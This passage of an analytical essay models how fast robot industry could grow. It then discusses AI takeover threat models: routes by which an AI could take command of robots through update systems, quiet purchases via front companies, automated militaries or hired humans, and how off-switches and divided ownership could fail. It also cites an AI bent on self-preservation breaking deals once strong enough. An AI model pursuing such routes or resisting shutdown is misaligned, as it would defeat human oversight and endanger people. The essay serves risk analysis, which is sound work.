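In general the series adds up to 2*n* years, which is two years for *n* = 1 and ten for *n* = 5. If cost fell smoothly instead of in steps, the total for *n* = 3 would be about 4.3 years. The table compares the stepwise case with an industry that keeps doubling once a year.

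| Years from the start | Size with no improvement | Size with *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4.5 | 23 times | 64 times |
| 5.25 | 38 times | 512 times |
| 5.6 | 49 times | 4,096 times |

Taken literally, this implies infinitely many robots after six years. That can't happen, because the Earth has limited material and sunlight, and the doubling time would soon be shorter than the time it takes to ship a motor. Costs also stop falling when a process gets close to its physical limits. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminum plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that.

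Slow learning in one essential industry could also hold back the rest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their projection leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which might get cheaper more slowly than robots. In the imaginary economy of machines and robots, for example, even free robots barely sped up growth.

Past cost curves may also be the wrong kind of evidence. They measure cost in money, and much of the fall came from using less labor, a saving that would no longer be worth much. Binder's historical tables suggest that this is a big problem. Between 1947 and 2017, the speed at which American industry could have copied itself fell by more than half, despite decades of practice and technical progress. An industry trying to grow fast would focus on saving equipment and materials instead, but the curves don't show how quickly it would learn to do that.

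A commenter argued that a superhuman AI would learn more from each robot it built, and so need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost. That seems plausible, though nobody has data on it. Computer chips are the fastest example in Davidson and Hadshar's list, with cost halving after 0.2 doublings, but they aren't good evidence for the claim because that figure counts doublings of research spending, not of chips made. The commonly quoted fall of 20% to 30% per doubling of chips made implies that cost halves after two or three doublings.

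### How lags blunt better designs

Better designs shorten the doubling time by less than one might expect, because new equipment takes time to build and deliver. Suppose each unit of capital (machines, buildings and robots) produces *a* units of new capital a year, and owners reinvest all of it. If it takes *L* years to enter service, the capital arriving today came from the stock that existed *L* years ago. In an economy growing steadily at a rate *g*, that stock was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so

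*g* = *a*·exp(−*gL*).

The unknown *g* is on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to find it by trial and error. With *a* = 2 and a lag of half a year, *g* is 1.13, since 2 × exp(−1.13 × 0.5) is also about 1.13. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 1.13 years, or 7.3 months.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (*a*) | Lag (*L*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 7.3 months |
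| 4 | 6 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 5.9 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 20 | 3 months | 1.6 months |

Making capital twice as productive cuts the doubling time by only a third, and making it ten times as productive speeds up growth only about threefold. With a six-month lag, doubling capital productivity (*a*) helps more than halving the lag when *a* is below about 6, and less when *a* is above that. An AI that was very good at design would therefore get most of its further gains from shortening the time between an order and a working machine.

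Lags also limit how much an experience curve can speed up growth. If cost halves every three doublings but new capital always arrives six months late, the first 15 doublings take about 7.6 years instead of 5.8. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but too slowly for the industry's size to become infinite in a finite number of years, as it would without the lag.

Some delays are easy to remove. Buyers wait years for a large power transformer, but only about three months of that is spent making it, and the rest is time in the queue. Binder's fastest scenario assumes that robots work around the clock, assemble prefabricated parts and never wait for a permit. Other delays come from physical processes or from finding faults. Concrete has to set, new furnace linings have to cure, and a batch of advanced chips takes about 90 days to go through a plant. Binder assumes an AI could cut most production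 times to a third, which seems optimistic for chips.

### Cheap power from new technology

The fourth part of Binder's series considers technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. It focuses on energy because, at current solar costs, electricity generation limits growth more than any other industry. Growth can't outpace the energy payback time, which Binder puts at 1.6 years for today's solar farms, including their share of the grid.

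Most of a solar panel's weight is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed one to last a single year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, with two very thin light-absorbing layers inside, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Making a square meter would take 4.1 megajoules, and at a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts on average, so its payback time would be

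4.1 million joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

Cables, voltage converters and batteries for the night raise this to about 10 days for a grid that sends power 1,000 km. Such a grid could double in about 16 days, counting the factories that make its parts and the time to build them. With delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, Binder's four designs still double in between ten days and a month.

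Nobody has built such a system. The light-absorbing material, perovskite, has worked well in laboratory cells but is not in use on this scale. An important catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Binder worked out many of the components with Claude. But the general argument doesn't depend on every detail, because a panel ten times worse would still generate as much energy as it took to make in 12 days.

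Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate in Binder's model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so the whole economy would still take about five and a half months to double. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Binder thinks that mining and smelting could expand quickly, but that robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to speed up because of their long supply chains.

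New processes can also fail. Titanium costs far more to make than physics requires, and engineers have repeatedly tried and failed to replace the energy-intensive process they use to make it. An AI might succeed, but this record is a reason not to count on a breakthrough in every industry that needs one.

### What AI can design now

AI in 2026 can design working mechanisms, provided it can test them in simulation and fix what goes wrong. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, May 2026) tested AI agents on 50 engineering briefs from patents, supplier datasheets and similar sources. One brief was for a single-seat off-road vehicle's steel-tube frame, which had to survive several kinds of impact and a rollover. The agents had to produce a complete computer model. The researchers then checked it with finite element analysis,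 in which software divides an object into small pieces and calculates how each one responds to a load.

In 400 first attempts, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no design that met every requirement. The best setup met about 20% of the requirements on average. Results improved a lot with repeated feedback. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 68 minutes on each of the 50 briefs, met 60.5% of the requirements and fully solved 9 briefs.

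Newer models had more success with a different set of problems in October. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) gave four models three hours per task to design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Between them, the models solved 34 of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex ones.

Results were much better with better tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 1 task when it had to devise its own checks, 8 when it also had a simulator, and 22 when a testing system showed which function had failed and by how much. In one case, Fable's gripper picked up an object and put it down, but the object tipped over and the next grasp missed it. Fable widened the contact pads and lowered the gripping force, and the gripper then worked twice in a row.

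All four models did worst on tasks that depend on contact between parts, such as locking, sliding and friction. This matters for robots because their gears and hands work by contact. The simulator could also treat a pair of gears as a perfect link, without calculating how the teeth touch, so a gearbox might pass the simulation even if its real teeth would wear out within days. Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed several designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer, as examples rather than to test how often the simulations are right.

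Other systems design robots or their parts from a description in words. *Lang2Morph* (2025) describes a system that designs robotic hands for a given task. It produced feasible designs about as often as a method that relies on experts' templates, and some of the hands worked in real tests of force, tool use and fine handling. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) applies a similar approach to continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. Given a goal such as crawling through a narrow tunnel, an agent designs a simulated robot and revises it over several rounds.

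Hands suited to their task are useful, but humanoid makers mainly need hands that last. A language model can propose a hundred finger designs in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out which of them survive a year of work. Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, argue that language models lack the physical understanding that reliable engineering requires. Their method, developed at two universities, a research center and the truck maker MAN, uses established engineering software to check each design. This works where engineers already have software they trust, which they have much more often for the strength of a bracket than for the wear of a tendon.

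### Robots in robot factories

UBTech opened a humanoid plant in Liuzhou, China, on September 12, 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that it covers 14,000 square meters and can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes. Digital systems from Siemens manage production, and robots help with manufacturing, testing and storage (Kanchwala, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, 2026).

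At ten minutes per robot, UBTech's line could meet its annual target of 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, less than one ordinary shift for a year, so it would be idle most of the time. Running nonstop, it would make more than 52,000 a year. One likely reason for the lower target is that UBTech doesn't expect to have parts or customers for more. If so, better management of the assembly line would add little, and an AI would help more by managing the suppliers.

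The plant also provides a rough check on how much floor space is needed to build robots. Its target is equivalent to 0.07 humanoids per square foot a year, a little below the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assumed. If the plant ran around the clock at full speed, it would make 0.35 per square foot. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take about 29 million square feet, or five or six very large plants instead of 20. Real lines stop for maintenance and faults, so the gain would be smaller, but a factory could still make many more robots without any new design.

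The robots assist in a plant that still relies on people and on parts from elsewhere, so UBTech's description of this as robots building robots is true only in a limited sense. Industrial arms have helped to make machinery for decades without making the industry self-reproducing. The more useful measure would be how many hours of human work go into each robot, including its parts, and how quickly that number falls.

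### Choosing which experiments to run

Much of the case for very fast improvement depends on AI being better than people at deciding what to try next. There is now good evidence that it is better at this in software. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the comparison measured judgment rather than programming skill.

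Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each contestant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, though the 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months over both periods.

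If the same skill carried over to hardware, an AI could develop a better actuator with less than half as many rounds of prototypes. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked answers. Each experiment ran on a single chip, and each contestant had 40 hours of computing in total, while a single durability test of a robot hand can take far longer.

Results from biology are less encouraging. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the scientists had to make a decision, then asked the agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

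The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Reilly and colleagues graded the agents against what the laboratory decided, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn scored what the experiments achieved. A choice that differed from the laboratory's might have worked just as well. Neither benchmark covers mechanical engineering, which has better simulators than biology but slower tests than software. Still, the model that beat experts at software experiments did not reliably match the laboratory's decisions, so its efficiency in software is a poor basis for predicting progress in robot hardware.

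Some steps will need physical tests, however well an AI chooses them. Simulations approximate friction and usually leave out small differences in parts, misaligned joints and variation in materials, any of which can make a mechanism jam. A new factory process has to run before anyone knows how many of its products are faulty. Testing for wear takes the longest. If a gearbox must last 6,000 hours, about three years of single shifts, a test rig running nonstop can complete those hours in 250 days. But if a robot is meant to work around the clock for three years, running the test nonstop saves no time. Engineers can overload parts to make them fail sooner, but only if they know how load affects wear, which they have to measure first for a new material.

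An AI with many workshops could test thousands of designs at once, but it would still need successive rounds of testing, because a later design often depends on how an earlier one failed. If each round took two weeks of design, three weeks to make the parts and five weeks of testing, an AI that did the design work instantly would shorten the round from ten weeks to eight. To go much faster, it would also have to make prototypes more quickly and learn to predict failures from the first days of a test.

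Short-lived equipment would ease the problem, because a machine that only has to last a year needs a much shorter test than one that has to last 30. An industry that replaces its machines every year also gets frequent chances to correct mistakes. It could even start production before the tests were finished and accept that some early models would break. That risk is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but much less so for a power grid that every other machine depends on.

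## How many robots an AI would need, and how it could come to command them

The forecasts so far count all robots, but an AI could use only those that carried out its instructions, which might be just a few even if millions existed. Most of the five million robot arms in factories run programs their owners chose, and they would stay fixed in place even with new software. A humanoid in a warehouse does tasks set by the company that bought it and often depends on its manufacturer's software.

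The number of robots an AI would need depends on its aim. At what might be called the site threshold, it has enough to act in one place, such as a laboratory or a data center. At the upkeep threshold, it has enough to keep its own computers powered and repaired, and to replace chips as they wear out. At the industry threshold, it has enough to replace the human industrial workforce, and could keep expanding without people.

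### From jobs to robots

Counting the people who do the work now gives a rough estimate of these thresholds. A full-time worker works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that never stopped could do 4.4 jobs. Allowing for charging and repairs, three or four is more realistic if the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it could do two at most.

An AI would need relatively few robots to staff one site. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its plant in Oregon, and 125 to 170 robots could cover their hours. AgiBot alone has built 20,000 robots, which is more than enough, but none of them has the skills to do most of the 500 jobs.

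For the upkeep threshold, the United States has the most detailed job figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), American utilities employed 612,000 people in October 2026. Mines, quarries and oil and gas fields employed 566,000, data centers and related computing services 455,000, and makers of chips and other electronic components 377,000. That is 2.0 million jobs, which would take

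2.0 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 to 2.0 million ÷ 3 ≈ 670,000 robots.

This estimate could be too high, because an AI would do the office work itself. The International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that applied technical roles such as electricians, pipefitters and line workers make up just over half of the world's energy workforce. If only half of the 2.0 million American jobs need a body, 250,000 to 335,000 robots would be enough.

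That figure is more likely to be too low. The United States imports most of its advanced chips, and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed on a guess that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. The electricity sector alone employs 22.6 million people worldwide, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. AI uses only part of that electricity, but it shares power lines and power stations with everyone else, so it couldn't easily maintain only the part it uses.

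The industry threshold is higher still. American mining, utilities, construction and manufacturing together employ 22.2 million people, or 14% of all payroll jobs outside farming. UN News (2026) reports that 186 million people worldwide are unemployed, a rate of 4.9%, which implies that about 3.6 billion are working. If 14% of them had industrial jobs, that would be 500 million people. The true number is probably higher, since so much manufacturing has moved to countries like China, but if robots used American methods, it would take fewer of them to make each ton of steel.

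The table compares these workforces with two fleets. Bank of America's forecast implies about 2.4 million humanoids at the end of 2030, and Binder's model of an automated American economy reaches 20 million robots around its fourth year.

| Work to take over | People doing it now | Robots needed | Share that 2.4 million robots could do | Share that 20 million robots could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
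| US power, mining, computing and chips | 2.0 million | 0.5–0.7 million | all | all |
| World electricity supply | 22.6 million | 5.7–7.5 million | 32–42% | all |
| US industry | 22.2 million | 5.6–7.4 million | 32–43% | all |
| World industry | about 500 million | 125–170 million | 1–2% | 12–16% |

By the table's figures, the gradual growth the bank forecasts would supply more than enough robots to meet the American version of the upkeep threshold. But the table assumes that every robot can do every job, obeys the same AI and is where the work is. Lee pointed out that people climb telephone poles, squeeze through crawl spaces and fix things at remote mines, and that a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. A substation that needs only an hour of repairs a month still needs a robot within driving distance, so 500,000 looks more like a minimum than an estimate.

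Robot bodies also can't make up for missing knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, other people might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI on this know-how, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. The second reply is weaker, because an experiment in a chip plant takes months and the old chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

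### When AI could do without people

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee put the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

They disagree less about manufacturing than these numbers suggest. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, so even Lee's range implies a doubling every 9 to 18 months, about as fast as several of the optimistic forecasts. They disagree mainly about when the good prototype will arrive. Lee doesn't think any existing humanoid qualifies, while Cotra suspects that the bodies are nearly adequate and mainly lack good enough control.

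A later post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, splits the question into stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it could just manage to keep production going without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt production more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when production would rise if the people left. Self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy in every industry needed to make and run AI, from mining to power generation.

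Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports Cotra's median date for parity in that whole chain as mid-2032, and gives its own median of late 2034 for a slightly harder milestone that includes being able to win wars. Adequacy would come earlier than either. These dates come from two people who work on the risk of AI takeover, and the Redwood post says its numbers shift from week to week. The dates fit the fleet sizes above only if AI starts by running a small supply chain, because a few million robots by 2032 is plausible even without a boom, but 125 million is not.

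*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper about machine industry in space, points out that dependence on people can decline in stages. So far, that decline has hardly begun where it matters most. The IEA says current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for manual workers who build, operate and maintain energy systems.

Power companies have strong reasons to change that. More than half of the roughly 700 firms, unions and educators in the IEA's survey reported critical hiring bottlenecks. For every young person who starts work on the grid, 1.4 workers are nearing retirement, and in nuclear power the figure is 1.7. If robots could do the work, these companies would buy them without prompting from an AI and use them for the same jobs an AI would need done.

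### How an AI could come to command robots

The most ordinary route is for owners to hand control to an AI because it is profitable. A company that lets an AI schedule its robots will want it to order spare parts too, and then to decide which factory to build next. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that fully automated growth requires AI to make managerial, political and military decisions, because everything else would be held up if people kept making them. That is true of the maximum growth rate, but owners could accept slower growth and keep making the decisions. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will instead voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls most real resources. Competition makes this prediction fairly believable, since a firm that waits for people to decide will lose orders to one that doesn't. Owners could take control back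 early on, but this gets harder once nobody on the staff remembers how to run the plant.

An AI could also acquire robots through companies that it manages or whose human directors follow its advice. At $35,000 each, 500,000 to 670,000 humanoids would cost about $18 billion to $23 billion, which is around five times what investors put into humanoid robotics in 2025 but well within the means of a large company. Getting the robots delivered would be harder than paying for them, because the order would be more than five times Bank of America's forecast for all humanoid shipments in 2026. Every supplier would know about an order that large. Smaller orders through many companies would attract less attention but take years to add up.

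States might build the fleet themselves. Binder notes that an automated economy could produce an arsenal without defense workers, and would need ever fewer soldiers to use it. Generals who feared that a rival's drones reacted faster would be under pressure to let an AI direct their own. Planned Obsolescence expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in its own production, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to. Such an AI would not need to seize weapons, because its government would already have given it them. Governments would also be less likely to reverse this route than any other, because one that switched off its arsenal would be defenseless against any rival that didn't.

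The last route is through software updates. Makers of networked robots can update thousands of machines at once, so whoever controls the update system can change how the whole fleet behaves. By the lower counts for the first half of 2026, AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. If both companies trusted an AI to write and approve their updates, it would have influence over most new humanoids, whoever owned them. So would an intruder who got into the same systems, and security is unlikely to be strong in a young industry that competes on price.

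Robots that rely on a large model in a data center are even more exposed, because that model already decides what they do. If one company's model planned the work of a million robots owned by a thousand customers, control would still be concentrated.

### How speed affects the danger

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's analysis, argue that rapid industrial growth would bring a takeover forward and could give the leading country a decisive advantage. Binder puts a number on the advantage: in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In general, if two rivals grow equally fast, the leader's advantage is

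2^(head start ÷ doubling time).

The number of industrial robot arms now doubles every eight years. At that rate, a two-year lead means having only 19% more robots. If the number doubled every six months, the same lead would mean having 16 times as many. A delay caused by a slow permit or a cautious parliament hardly matters today, but it could then decide who has most of the world's industry.

The fourfold advantage Binder describes wouldn't appear at once, because energy output in Binder's model takes four to five years to double the first time. A country that started two years earlier would at first have less than 50% more energy than its rival, but it could have several times as many robots because robot production starts so small.

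Forethought's podcast goes further and suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be like having a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the fact that an economy growing 2.3% a year doubles in 30 years. But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of economic size alone, because having twice as many of today's missiles is not the same as having missiles from 30 years in the future.

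Faster growth would also give people less time to react. Growing from 500,000 robots to the industry threshold of 125 million takes eight doublings. During that period, an AI might be able to survive without people but could not outproduce them, and people might still win a conflict. The period would last eight years if the number of robots doubled every year, and four years if it doubled every six months. It would last about nine months at the five-week doubling time of Feynman's tiny machine shops, if they could sustain that rate.

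Some of the danger comes from people, because a small group that commanded the robots could hold power against everyone else's wishes, even if the AI did exactly as it was told. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped to hold them to account. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their populations, and an automated economy could put every government in that position.

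### Visible factories, off switches and rival owners

Fast production probably would not by itself give an AI power, partly because it would be hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI's robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and concedes that concealing it could be difficult. Even ten million humanoids a year would take between five and twenty very large plants, along with their suppliers, power lines and truck traffic. The weakness of this argument is that the plants would be a successful industry, so people would see the robots but no reason to stop making them.

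Owners can also switch robots off. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, so anyone who controlled the chargers could stop a fleet in an afternoon. This is a strong safeguard as long as people run the electricity supply. It fails at the upkeep threshold, when robots run the supply, and it becomes harder to use well before then. If robots did half of the maintenance on a city's grid, for example, switching them off would put the city's power at risk.

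Stopping the factories would be harder than stopping a fleet. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, production would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from building robots, and the benefit of breaking the agreement would grow each year. Binder concludes that some country would build them. But the most advanced chips depend on a single supplier of lithography machines, so a few governments could slow every country down, at least for several years.

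Dividing the robots among many owners is a better protection, if their AIs are really separate. If ten companies each had a tenth of the world's robots and ran them with different AI systems, an AI that turned on its owner would face the other nine fleets. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such a balance would last. Deals between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning, but an AI bent on preserving itself would keep a deal only until it was strong enough to break it. Fast doubling of robot numbers makes an AI more likely to become that strong, because a small head start turns into a large one. The protection disappears if several owners use the same model or update system.

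Rapid growth in robot fleets is therefore most dangerous when it favors one owner or one AI. If a dozen independent owners all doubled their fleets every year, their relative strength would stay the same. But if one owner started two years early, or one AI ran most of the fleets, the same growth rate could give it a decisive advantage.

### Acting through people

An AI may not need to wait for robots. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that an AI could use human infrastructure until it had built its own, starting with machines that people have already made. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares a large population of AIs to skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet, and who would be dangerous without ever coming to Earth.

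People already do the upkeep, mostly for pay. Technicians repair power lines without checking whose computers use the electricity, so an AI with an income could keep its chips running by paying its electricity bill. It could hire other people through ordinary contracts and advise them through earpieces, which could let them do work they had never trained for. Lee thought it might be technically possible for an AI to make all of a society's decisions, and for people with cameras and earpieces to carry them out, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Lee hoped that nobody would put up with such a society.

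Depending on people would still restrain an AI. AI Impacts observes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. Workers could also strike, and a strike by grid engineers would hurt an AI as much as anyone. The upkeep threshold therefore matters a great deal for human extinction but less for takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and rulers have always relied on the labor of the people they ruled.

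An AI would need fewer people as it moved from depending on them fully to not depending on them at all. Cotra thinks it is crucial whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because it might find or coerce a thousand helpers but could hardly do that with a million. Lee doubts that the number could fall to the thousands before robots can do everything, since the tasks that still need people are scattered across the world. That is a good reason to expect the last stage of replacing people to take a long time, though an AI that planned for it could concentrate its supply chain in fewer places.

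### Robot counts as a warning sign

Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones with mediocre hands, as an early sign that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026. By Lee's test, this growth is weak evidence that self-sufficient AI will arrive sooner than Lee's median estimate of 50 years. It is weak because some of the robots are used for performances such as tea ceremonies.

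The number of humanoids sold will soon be a poor guide to whether an AI could do without people. If shipments grow as Bank of America expects, makers will have sold about 600,000 humanoids by the end of 2028, which is within the range for the American version of the upkeep threshold. But few of them are likely to be able to rewire a substation, and they will belong to thousands of owners. Humanoids could also be the wrong machines to count. Cotra mainly expects general-purpose robots to automate the AI supply chain, but thinks specialized ones might account for much of the drop in the number of people needed. In that case, an AI could come to need far fewer people while humanoids were still rare.

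Cotra would prefer a map of everything that goes into making and running AI, showing what people and machines do at each step and how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. Nobody has made one, but parts of it would be easy to measure, such as how long a power station or a chip plant can run without anyone going in. Regulators could also ask robot makers how many machines take updates from the same system, and which AI model approves those updates.

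Even a good map would not show an AI that worked through people, because a company or ministry that followed an AI's advice on everything would employ as many people as before and might not own any robots.
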